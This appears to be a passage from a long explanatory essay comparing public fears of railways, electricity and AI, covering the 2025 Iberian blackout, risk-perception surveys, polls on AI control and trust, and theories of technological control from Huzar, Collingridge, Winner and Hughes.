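The frequency of the current shows whether power stations are supplying as much electricity as customers are using. In Europe, alternating current completes fifty cycles a second, a frequency of 50 hertz, and the large generators turn in step with it. When customers use more than the stations are supplying, the extra energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down. The frequency then falls across the whole grid, and equipment hundreds of miles apart can respond without anyone making a telephone call.

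A grid has little time to respond to a sudden loss of supply. Suppose its spinning machines hold enough energy, *E*, to meet the whole demand for five seconds, and a tenth of the supply suddenly disappears. The energy of a spinning machine rises with the square of its speed, so the frequency *f* falls at a rate of *fP*/2*E*, where *P* is the missing power. In this example, the rate is 50 × 0.1/(2 × 5), or half a hertz per second. If nothing else changed, the frequency would fall from 50 to 49 hertz in two seconds. The European grid's first automatic reserves must start to act within two seconds and reach full strength within thirty, according to a briefing from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU, 2025).

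If the reserves are not enough, operators can start more generators, reduce deliveries to some customers or separate part of the network from the rest, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *A Look Back at the Iberian Peninsula Blackout on April 28, 2025*. The last resort is load shedding, in which automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to keep the others supplied.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

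At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than twenty years and the first to begin with voltage that was too high. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, who investigated for almost a year and presented their conclusions in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

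Frequency is the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing work for customers. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a long line carrying little current produces reactive power.

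The trouble began half an hour earlier with two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the network. Bialek attributes the first to faulty controls at a solar plant. Following their procedures, the operators connected more lines and cut exports to France, and the swings died down. But the lines now carried less current, so the voltage rose.

Spain had few ways to bring the voltage down quickly. Only ten conventional power stations were adjusting it continuously, and few of them were in the south. A power station in Andalusia had dropped out of the schedule the evening before. According to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), the Spanish operator replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch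 them on by hand. About 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32.

Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they did not help to limit the rise. Large plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in under a minute, and *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that they also stopped absorbing about 100 units of reactive power. The voltage climbed further, and automatic equipment then began to disconnect power plants to protect them.

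| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, with the loss of 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, with the loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnected, with the loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell, Iberia lost step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding began |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |
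| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stopped exporting power to France |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained. The transformer near Granada disconnected while the main grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, well under Spain's limit of 435. Its protective relay responded to overvoltage at the plant, and the panel found that many such relays had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid.

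Load shedding then made matters worse. It is designed for a grid with too little generation and falling frequency, and Iberia had both by 12:33:19. But disconnecting customers raised the voltage again, because they stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines that had supplied them carried even less current. On Lisbon's funicular a few months later, the brakes also came on and failed to prevent the accident. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only fast automatic equipment could have held the voltage down.

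A fuse can make a house safe by cutting off the power, because a house without power is safe for most purposes, but on a grid a total loss of power is itself the accident. Each relay that disconnected a power plant may have saved expensive machinery, but together the relays blacked out two countries. Automatic disconnection did work at the border, where it kept the failure from spreading through the rest of Europe.

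### Rules that had gone out of date

The panel found no single cause and did not assign legal blame. Renewable energy was involved, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* rejects the claim that there was simply too much of it. Bialek says the system had more than enough spinning machinery to steady its frequency. The wind and solar plants could have helped control voltage if Spain had required it. Portugal already required this, and no Portuguese plant disconnected until the collapse was almost complete. Spain did require conventional power stations to help, but some fell short and faced no financial penalty.

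Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, concludes that the root cause was institutional rather than technical. That goes a little further than the panel, which also listed faulty settings and slow equipment, though it did say the remedies were already technically feasible. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports the panel's warning that technical rules go out of date and need regular review. Electricity was one of the most heavily regulated industries in Spain, yet its rules were written for a grid with fewer solar panels.

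### Restarting the grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers cannot restart a failed network all at once. They begin with stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric ones, and connect small areas to them one at a time. Each time they add customers, they must increase generation to match the added demand, or the network will fail again.

Spain first drew power from France and Morocco and then used its own self-starting power stations. Portugal started with two such stations and later got help from Spain. By 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, eight separate islands of the grid had power again. Portugal's main transmission grid was back at 00:22, about twelve hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 04:00, about sixteen hours after it. Many places had power sooner.

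The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, called the recovery from the Iberian blackout "swift and effective" but said that nobody had ever tested the whole process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The operators partly improvised the recovery. Some of the stations in the emergency plans were unavailable when the operator needed them. Others failed to start, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

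Spain has since begun to let renewable plants control voltage. In April 2026 its competition watchdog, the CNMC, opened nearly a hundred cases against companies in the industry. The CNMC said the cases do not in themselves blame those companies for the blackout, according to González's *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout* (2026). It classed only three as very serious, including one against the grid operator's parent company, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). It proposed the first fines in December 2026, nineteen months after the blackout. They are for minor breaches, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

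## Do people feel in control of trains and electricity?

Fail-safe brakes and utility commissions gave control to drivers, inspectors and officials, but almost none to passengers and householders. If people stop fearing a technology only once they feel in control of it themselves, trains and electricity should still frighten them. Psychologists have asked people about both fear and the feeling of control, but only recently.

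### Thirty activities on nine scales

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues published a study of how people judge risk. They questioned 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, an American civic group, about thirty activities and technologies, including swimming, smoking, railroads, electric power and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in August 2013 with the same items and almost the same wording. They recruited 83 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. The remaining 75 each took about ninety minutes and earned $3.

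Some participants first judged how risky each activity was to society, and others how beneficial. Everyone then rated all thirty from 1 to 7 on nine scales. The scales asked:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether the harm comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- how far a person can control it
- whether it is new or old
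- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The control question was how far people could, "by personal skill or diligence, avoid death or serious injury". It measured only personal control, so even a passenger who completely trusts the driver and the brakes should give trains a low score.

Respondents to the dread question judged whether people have "learned to live with" a risk and can think about it fairly calmly, or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction". They were judging people in general, so a nervous passenger could truthfully answer that most people are calm. The first option also combines calm with habit, which makes it harder to tell whether familiarity explains the calm.

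### Dread and the unknown

The nine scales overlap a great deal. For example, activities whose risks seemed new also tended to have risks that the people exposed to them did not understand. Factor analysis, a statistical method, replaces overlapping scores with a few combined ones, called factors, that keep most of the differences between the items. In 2013, two factors accounted for 84 per cent of the variation across the nine scales.

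Researchers distinguish between unknown risk and dread risk. An activity scores high on unknown risk if its risks are new, scientists and the people exposed know little about them, and the harm is delayed. Dread risk combines gut fear with lack of control and the power to kill many people at once, and to a lesser extent with involuntary exposure and likely death.

Studies differ on whether lack of control goes with dread. In the 1978 data it went mainly with the unknown factor, but in later studies it went with the dread factor. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half of the risks it examined. *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, which had 973 people rate consumer products, found that control went with blame and responsibility instead of dread. So people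 can judge how frightened they are separately from whether they could protect themselves.

### How trains and electric power scored

These are some of the average scores that Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained in 2013. Commercial aviation is a useful comparison because its passengers, like train passengers, depend on somebody else's skill.

| Scale | Railroads | Electric power | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power | Average of all 30 |
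|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal control (7 = controllable) | 3.52 | 4.08 | 2.68 | 2.19 | 4.32 |
| Dread (7 = most dreaded) | 2.47 | 2.56 | 4.49 | 5.28 | 2.84 |
| Newness (7 = old and familiar) | 6.12 | 5.37 | 5.47 | 3.73 | 5.33 |
| Catastrophe (7 = kills many at once) | 5.08 | 3.65 | 6.00 | 5.97 | 3.19 |
| Severity (7 = certain to be fatal) | 4.81 | 3.97 | 5.57 | 5.71 | 4.16 |

People rated both railroads and electric power below average for personal control, but dreaded both less than average. The result is much clearer for railroads, because electric power was only 0.24 points below average for control, a gap that may be due to chance with so few participants.

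Railroads are unusual because people normally dread an activity more when they feel less control over it. Across the thirty activities, the correlation between control and dread was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse linear relationship. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 0.90 for control and 0.92 for dread, so the best-fitting straight line has a slope of −0.70 × 0.92/0.90, or about −0.72. Each one-point drop in control therefore goes with about 0.72 points more dread. Railroads were 0.80 points below average for control, so the line predicts a dread score of 2.84 + 0.72 × 0.80, or about 3.4. Their actual score was almost a point lower. For nuclear power, the line predicts about 4.4, and the actual score was almost a point higher.

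Only commercial aviation, nuclear power and private flying scored higher than railroads for catastrophe, or killing many people at once. Participants evidently knew that a train crash can be a disaster and that a passenger can do little about it, which makes it more surprising that they thought people were calm about trains.

People also thought they had little choice about living with electricity. They rated electric power 4.24 on the voluntariness scale, where 7 means involuntary, and rated only nuclear power and pesticides as more involuntary.

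Participants were calm about the two technologies but did not think they were safe. When they scored the risk of dying from each activity, giving 10 to the least risky, railroads averaged 35 and electric power 33, close to the average of about 35 for all thirty activities. When asked how much safer each would have to be, participants on average wanted almost no change to either. But they also wanted skiing to be seven to twelve times safer and smoking to stay roughly as risky as it was, so their answers to that question are hard to take at face value.

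People's calm about trains and electricity may not be well informed either. *Rating the Risks*, which used the same thirty activities, compared three groups of lay people with a group of experts. The experts' judgements closely followed annual deaths, while lay judgements did so only loosely. The experts also rated electric power as riskier than the lay groups did. When asked to imagine a disastrous year for nuclear power, more than a quarter of the lay people in one part of the study expected at least 100,000 deaths, so the thought of a single terrible accident influenced them far more than the ordinary annual toll.

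### Familiarity, benefit and trust

Familiarity seems to explain little of people's calm about railroads and electric power. Railroads had one of the highest scores for being old and familiar, and nuclear power had the lowest. But across all thirty activities the correlation between that scale and dread was only −0.19, so familiarity accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in dread. Participants rated commercial aviation as slightly more familiar than electric power but dreaded it far more. Handguns scored 5.74 for familiarity and 4.36 for dread.

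Comparing ratings from 1978 and 2013 helps show whether a technology becomes less frightening with time, which comparing different technologies at one moment cannot do. People rated the thirty activities as much more familiar in 2013 than in 1978 (an average of 5.33, up from 4.41) and more controllable (4.32, up from 3.73). Average dread barely changed, from 2.85 to 2.84. If familiarity or a sense of control reliably reduced dread, the average should have fallen.

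That conclusion is tentative because the two groups of participants were so different. The average also hides changes in opposite directions. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's chart, every form of transport moved down on the dread factor, commercial aviation most of all, while vaccinations and school and college football moved up. Railroads were already about 150 years old in 1978, so if getting used to them made people less afraid, it could have done so long before anyone was surveyed.

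Benefit explains people's calm about trains and electricity less well. Electric power fits, since participants scored its benefits at 86, the highest of the thirty. But they gave railroads and nuclear power similar benefit scores, 61 and 58, and dreaded nuclear power more than twice as much. Surgery came second of the thirty for both benefit, at 75, and dread, at 4.58. People who need an operation usually have it despite the dread. A large benefit can explain why people put up with something without being calm about it.

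Participants' risk and benefit scores for the thirty activities were not significantly related in either 1978 or 2013. Researchers have often found, however, that people see useful technologies as safer, a pattern that *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes as consistent from nuclear energy to genetically modified food.

Trust in operators may be the most plausible explanation, but these data cannot test it because none of the nine scales covered whether the people who run a technology are competent or honest, or whether anyone inspects them. A passenger might be calm because they trust the driver and the fail-safe brakes. Commercial aviation is harder to explain this way, because airlines also have trained crews and strict inspection. People may trust airlines less than railways, or trust may calm them less when they expect a crash to kill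 everyone on board. A survey that added questions about trust to the original nine scales could separate these possibilities.

### Limits of the ratings

Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that the two studies, with 75 and 76 participants, were each too small for a proper statistical comparison of the two sets of factors. Their participants also leaned left, with 52 per cent calling themselves Democrats compared with 31 per cent nationally. All of them were American, and most Americans do not often take a train.

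The participants agreed less about control than about any of the other eight scales. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, where 1 means that everyone put the activities in the same order, the control scale scored 0.24. The railroad score of 3.52 is an average of opinions that differed widely. The correlation of −0.70 also comes from averages for each activity, not from individuals' ratings, so it does not show whether people who feel especially helpless on a train also dread trains more than other passengers do.

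The ratings show that people today can live calmly with a technology over which they have little personal control. But nobody gave these nine scales to passengers in 1830 or to New Yorkers in 1889, so the ratings cannot show whether people were once terrified of the technology, or when any terror ended. Passenger numbers are a poor substitute, because frightened people travelled too.

The survey also covered only the risk of dying from electricity, and gave electrocution and the deaths of coal miners as examples. Many people now fear losing the supply. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 47.1 per cent of Americans were afraid or very afraid that the electrical grid would collapse, almost as many as the 49.2 per cent who feared that AI would replace people at work.

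### AI on the same scales

Several recent studies of AI use the methods of Fischhoff and his colleagues, but a score for AI that can be compared with the 3.52 for railroads is hard to find. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) calls AI "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". The description is plausible, but the paper bases it on theory rather than ratings.

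The ratings in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are mostly useful for the question of benefit. According to Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, 1,100 people in Germany judged 71 statements about what AI might do. Perceived benefit counted for more than perceived risk in their overall verdicts, with weights of 0.71 and −0.50. People can still be uneasy about something they judge favourably, as with surgery.

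It is also uncertain whether people see AI mainly as a catastrophic risk, the way they see nuclear power. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with more than ten thousand people in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich reports that participants worried more about harms AI is already causing than about a future catastrophe, even after reading apocalyptic warnings.

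### Polls about controlling AI

Pollsters ask about control more directly, but they use the word for different things. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025 how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives. Fifty-seven per cent said not too much or none, 30 per cent said some, and 13 per cent said a great deal or quite a bit. Sixty-one per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up six points from 2024, and 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had.

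Those answers resemble the voluntariness score for electric power more than the control score for railroads, because Pew asked about being able to avoid AI, not about staying safe while using it. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, instead asked whether AI made important areas of people's lives, such as work or family, feel "uncontrollable".

Other polls asked about public regulation. From 13 to 15 May, CBS News (2026) asked American adults whether government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately. Only 6 per cent said it certainly would and 26 per cent that it probably would, while 47 per cent said probably not and 20 per cent certainly not. Even so, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found in an August 2026 survey that 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict rules for AI.

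*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts, rather than the public, whether "we can always just turn off our AI's if they behave badly". Fifteen per cent of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" agreed, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. The term refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. Learning about safety research may make experts doubt that AI can always be turned off, but experts who already doubted this may also have been more likely to read that research.

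In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), most Americans surveyed wanted AI as capable as human experts never to exist, or to exist only after somebody had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and people are more likely to choose safety as a condition when a question offers it. The result indicates that people would demand control and safety, but not whether they think AI can meet those conditions.

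### Using AI without trusting it

AI use is spreading quickly, which also offers a chance to see how familiarity affects people's attitudes. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey, found that about half of American adults reported using chatbots and about a quarter used them every day. Majorities still thought that AI was advancing too quickly. In the same month, YouGov (2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and that 58 per cent trusted it little or not at all.

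Trust in AI has not grown along with its use. Gallup (2026) reports that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025, though still more than in 2023 and 2024. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether people viewed AI scientists negatively merely because the field was new. Opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common. In both years, according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, AI scientists scored lowest on the question about unintended consequences. But one or two years is a short test, and trains and electric light had far longer to become ordinary.

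Party politics also affects the answers. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56, according to Rutgers University. Overall confidence stayed at about 46 per cent. Both parties were judging the same technology, so at least some of the change probably reflects opinions of the companies and politicians behind it.

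Nearly all these polls are American, and Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. In a global poll that GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, people in the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better, while people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive.

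## Can a society steer a technology once it spreads?

A passenger who rides calmly on a train may have had no say in whether the railway came to their town. Better brakes ease the fear that a train will run away, but they don't address the fear that nobody can steer the technology as a whole.

British clocks are a small example of a change that railways brought about before Parliament acted. Towns used to set their clocks by the sun, so Bristol was about ten minutes behind London. Railways needed a single time for their timetables, and most towns gave in and adopted London's. Parliament made it the legal time only in 1880, when the change was largely complete. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) counts early railways among the systems that altered people's social lives and even their sense of space and time.

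### Huzar and the burden of proof

Eugène Huzar, a French lawyer, built a theory on this second fear. He published *La Fin du monde par la science* ("The End of the World Through Science") in April 1855 and a longer sequel, *L'Arbre de la science*, in 1857. Fressoz (2007) writes in *Beck Back in the 19th Century* that historians had forgotten him. Huzar opposed progress that had no guide, but insisted that he was at war with "neither science nor progress". According to a preprint of the same article, he traced the idea to his time as a medical student, when he saw a carbon dioxide experiment explode and kill the experimenter.

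Huzar reasoned that because science is experimental, people learn what an invention does only after they have used it. Since inventions grow more powerful faster than foresight improves, he concluded that somebody would eventually do something whose consequences were too large for anyone to learn from. In the sequel he took his evidence from railway disasters, which had made death "collective" where accidents used to kill people one at a time. He also speculated that canals between oceans might disturb the currents, and that carbon dioxide from a century or two of burning coal and clearing forests might upset the planet's balance.

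He therefore wanted to require scientists to show that a mine or a canal was harmless before anyone dug it. A world council of elected scientists, kept informed by telegraph, would license large projects and dangerous experiments.

In the 1842 railway accident near Versailles, an axle snapped although it was new and made of good iron. The Academy of Sciences could not agree why. Its members suggested rust, magnetism, a change in the structure of the metal and tiny cracks caused by vibration. The last is close to what engineers now call metal fatigue, but nobody could have looked it up before the crash.

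Railways are a poor model for a technology that could end the world. Each accident did limited damage, so engineers and inspectors survived to study it and develop better brakes. Huzar's conclusion depends on a technology whose first major failure would leave no one to learn from it.

Huzar's remedy has a problem too. A rule that demands proof of harmlessness ignores the harm done by waiting, as the French dispute over smallpox vaccination shows. Marcus Herz, a doctor who opposed the new vaccine, wanted vaccinators to stop and watch their existing patients for eight or ten years. If all went well, they could vaccinate another 100,000 people, and they would make the practice universal only after a generation. Smallpox would have gone on killing in the meantime. Huzar also admitted that his council could only delay the catastrophe, since it would depend on the same short-sighted science.

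Huzar's first book sold well and was in its third edition by 1865. It appeared shortly before Paris opened its Universal Exhibition, where five million visitors admired the latest machines. Every major French periodical reviewed the book, mostly with praise, though Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* reviewed it less favourably. The compliments that Fressoz quotes may be selective, since at least one comes from Huzar's own sequel, and authors choose which reviews to reprint. Still, the book's success is good evidence that many readers in the 1850s had doubts about where progress was going.

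### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that people still cite. While a technology is young, a society could still change it, but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, the effects of a technology appear only as people build it, use it widely and arrange their businesses and lives around it, and those arrangements also make it hard to change.

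Collingridge thought societies could keep some control over technology. Because people will always make mistakes about it, he argued, they should prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. By this reasoning, many small power stations are better than a few enormous ones, and low fixed costs are better than high ones, even though a large station may produce cheaper electricity.

He also described a trap he called the "hedging circle". Planners fear running short of electricity, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations. Customers then use the extra supply. The forecast looks correct, and alternatives such as using less energy never get a fair trial.

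Some critics complain that Collingridge separates technology from society too sharply, as if engineers finished an invention and then handed it over. Genus and Stirling add that he never explains how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence a decision when powerful companies oppose them.

The first half of the dilemma is also weaker for societies that adopt a technology later. Newcastle's council insisted on buried wires from the start because it had seen the tangle of overhead wires in other cities, while New York had to cut down poles that were already carrying its street lighting. *Momentum*, an essay on technology and development, argues that countries such as China can learn in the same way from the mistakes of countries that industrialised earlier. Collingridge allowed for some of this, since he thought people could learn from similar past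 decisions, but the first society to adopt a technology has no earlier adopters to learn from.

### Drift and momentum

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argues that people have lost their bearings and that technology "continually surprises us". In his view, they accepted the disruption it caused as inevitable because nobody asked whether there were other possibilities. He calls it "drift" when unintended effects accumulate until a society has moved a long way in a direction that nobody chose. He uses "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their aims to fit the means they have. A town that moved its market day to suit the train timetable would be a modest example.

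"Technology" can mean almost anything here. Winner points out that an American dictionary of 1909 defined it as industrial science, and that by the 1970s people used it for tools, organisations, methods and all of them together. Calling something so broad out of control can hide the people who made the decisions. Railway directors chose the routes, and members of parliament voted for the Acts. Winner could fairly reply that none of them chose the total result. But talk of technology as beyond our control may also discourage people from trying to steer it. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

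In *Networks of Power* (1983), Thomas Hughes, the historian who exposed Harold Brown's dealings with Edison, argued that society shapes a large technical system while it is young, and that the system gathers "momentum" as it grows. Factories make its parts, colleges train its engineers, and banks have lent money that will be repaid only if the system survives. All of them have reasons to keep it going the same way. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes says both that technology has "a tremendous momentum" and that people express their own virtues and sins in it.

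Sovacool and colleagues object that this account ends too soon, because old systems get rearranged, run into opposition and sometimes decline, as American electric streetcars and British coal did. The idea of momentum is also circular if historians find it only in systems that lasted. Momentum explains a system's survival only if historians can identify the particular investments and habits that blocked a change people had reason to want.

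### Britain's two railway gauges

A railway's gauge is the distance between its two rails. Most early British lines used 4 feet 8½ inches. The Great Western Railway, on Brunel's advice, chose a little over seven feet, for speed and stability. The difference did little harm while the lines were separate. Once they met, passengers travelling from one gauge to the other had to change trains, and freight such as coal had to be moved between wagons.

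A made-up example shows how the worse gauge can win. Suppose the broad gauge is worth £5,000 a year more to any company than the narrow one, and each connection with a line of the same gauge is worth £3,000. A new company that will connect with two narrow lines and no broad ones gains £6,000 by building narrow and £5,000 by building broad. It builds narrow, so the next company has one more narrow line to connect with. Each company chooses sensibly, but if the first lines had been broad, they would all have built broad and earned more.

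*Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) simulates choices of track gauge on a computer and concludes that chance events, reinforced by positive feedback, determined the gauges of Britain, continental Europe, North America and Australia. India and Australia still have more than one gauge, and Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* calls the breaks between them an expensive burden on trade.

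Britain's government tried to standardise track gauge after railways had spread. A royal commission judged the broad gauge technically superior but recommended getting rid of it, because most lines were narrow and converting them would cost too much, according to the encyclopedia article *Royal Commission on Railway Gauges*. The Board of Trade then proposed a rule with exceptions for short branches and for lines south of the London to Bristol route, as Hansard's *Railways* records. The Act of August 1846 (Irish Statute Book, *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846*) generally required new passenger lines to use 4 feet 8½ inches in Great Britain and 5 feet 3 inches in Ireland, but let companies keep what they had already built.

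The Great Western kept its broad gauge until 1892. NRM Friends' *The End of the Great Western Railway's Broad Gauge* explains that for 31 of the broad gauge's 57 years, the company also laid more and more mixed track, which could carry both broad-gauge and standard-gauge trains. In the last stage, workers converted about 165 miles of line west of Exeter in one weekend without an accident, according to a company board minute reprinted in *Engineering Wonders of the World*.

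The second half of Collingridge's dilemma fits this history well. Parliament did not act until eleven years after the Great Western received its own Act, and by then it could choose between the gauges only by asking which would cost less to abolish. The first half fits less well. Anyone in 1835 could see that a seven-foot train would not run on narrower track, though it was uncertain how much traffic would need to cross from one gauge to the other. The history also shows Hughes's momentum, because the miles of narrow track outweighed the commission's technical judgement. Parliament was still able to decide, but momentum had made the narrow gauge more expensive to abolish, and Parliament chose to keep it.

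Countries also differed on who built the railways and where, which matters far more than gauge. *technological inevitability* (2008), an essay on the history of technology, cites the sociologist Frank Dobbin's comparison of how the United States, Britain and France used the railway. The French state planned its main lines, for instance, while Britain mostly left the routes to companies.

### Alternating current and London's ten frequencies

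Alternating current won its dispute with direct current in the 1890s and still supplies wall sockets. Its success began with a real advantage, although its persistence looks like momentum. To deliver power *P* at voltage *V*, a line must carry a current of *P*/*V*, and a line with resistance *R* then wastes (*P*/*V*)²*R* as heat. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss to a hundredth. In the 1880s, only alternating current could use transformers to get that saving cheaply.

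*Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), an essay on Hughes's book, argues that direct current could have won if engineers had made suitable breakthroughs. That is true, but the electronic converters it needed came decades later. Now that engineers have them, long direct-current links connect national grids, and phones and computers convert the alternating current from the socket into direct current. Homes still receive alternating current, largely because existing networks and appliances depend on it. But alternating current also works well, so its survival is weak evidence that society is stuck with a mistake.

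The episode also shows the risk of acting early. Edison's proposed ban on alternating current would have been a blunder, even though it would have come at exactly the stage when Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control.

Politics shaped the form of a technology much more strongly in London. In the early twentieth century, Chicago had one unified electricity supply from a few large stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 49 types of supply system and ten different frequencies, according to Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*. A Londoner could use four different kinds of electricity in a day, for making toast, working in an office, walking home under street lamps and reading in bed. British engineers were as good as those elsewhere. Hughes attributes the fragmentation to Parliament, whose laws from 1882 onwards protected the powers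 of local authorities, and to boundaries that engineers complained were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". Londoners paid more for electricity and used less.

Britain did steer electricity, and local government kept control of it for decades. Although the law had a purpose, it also led to ten different supply frequencies, which nobody had voted for. This was a case of Winner's drift, and Parliament began to correct it with the national grid in 1926.

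### Whether resistance made technologies safer

Fressoz uses Huzar's world to argue that what historians call "resistance" to progress was crucial in making technologies safer in every case he studied. By his account, objectors changed inventions as well as slowing them down.

His best case is the soda works at Septêmes, near Marseille. In the early nineteenth century, their hydrochloric acid fumes damaged vines and olive trees for miles around. In 1816 the prefect, the government's local representative, jailed the leaders of the protests and sent police to guard the factories. The farmers and landowners went to court instead. In the 1820s about a tenth of all civil cases in Marseille and Aix were against chemical manufacturers, and some lawyers advanced small farmers the court fees in return for a share of the damages.

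Objectors had more success with arguments about spoiled air, water and landscape than with arguments about health, because parish records showed no clear rise in deaths. In 1826 the royal court at Aix accepted that owners could claim for "moral damage" as well as lost crops, and some large landowners received as much as 80,000 francs. The objectors also asked for as many chemical tests as possible, because they knew that the losing factory would pay for them. An expert's report could cost over a thousand francs even when the damages were only a few francs.

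Pollution had become expensive enough for the manufacturers to look for a solution. Well-known engineers from Paris failed to find one. A local manufacturer named Rougier then sent the fumes through half-mile tunnels in the chalk hills. Chalk is calcium carbonate, which reacts with hydrochloric acid and removes it from the air. The reaction also eats away the chalk, so the factory had to rebuild its tunnels every two years. Manufacturers kept this up only where the neighbours kept suing, and the fumes continued elsewhere.

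The lawsuits worked because the victims owned property, could identify the factory that had harmed them, and had judges willing to make it pay more than a remedy would cost. Railway passengers were in a worse position. After the Versailles accident, prosecutors charged the company and its officers with manslaughter. The company's lawyers argued that progress required heroic sacrifices, and the public prosecutor replied that engineers were free to be heroes but not to sacrifice passengers. The experts contradicted one another about the axle, the court could not establish guilt, and the victims received no compensation.

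Many opponents of railways did nothing to make them safer. The landowners who blocked the London and Birmingham line got more money for their land, and the crowd that stoned surveyors near Liverpool did not bring about better brakes. Most of the pressure that improved safety came from people who accepted railways and wanted better ones, such as the inspectors and MPs behind the 1889 Act, passed after the Armagh accident. The American law of 1893 is closer to the Septêmes example, because it made it harder for a railroad to avoid compensating a worker injured by illegal equipment.

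New York's courts at first hindered efforts to control electricity, granting injunctions that protected the companies' overhead wires until the death of John Feeks made that hard to defend. In Montreal, fire insurers finally got the wires buried by threatening to withdraw cover.

Fressoz's thesis therefore holds in a narrower form for railways and electricity. Complaints made these technologies safer when they made harm costly to the companies responsible, and when someone had a remedy to sell or could invent one. Outright opposition was neither necessary nor enough. Even his own article doesn't support his phrase "every case", since it describes the opponents of vaccination at length without showing that they made vaccines safer.

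## Does a record of mistaken fears show that a new fear is mistaken?

The farmers near Marseille who complained about acid fumes were right about the harm, and so were the MPs who wanted automatic brakes. Writers who use history to calm people about AI usually pick complaints that came to nothing. Their argument goes like this:

1. People widely feared many new technologies in the past.
2. Those fears were mistaken.
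3. The fear of AI is a fear of the same kind.
4. So the fear of AI is probably mistaken.

The argument uses past technologies as a reference class, a set of cases for estimating how likely an outcome is in a new case. It therefore needs an accurate record of those cases and good reasons for including AI among them.

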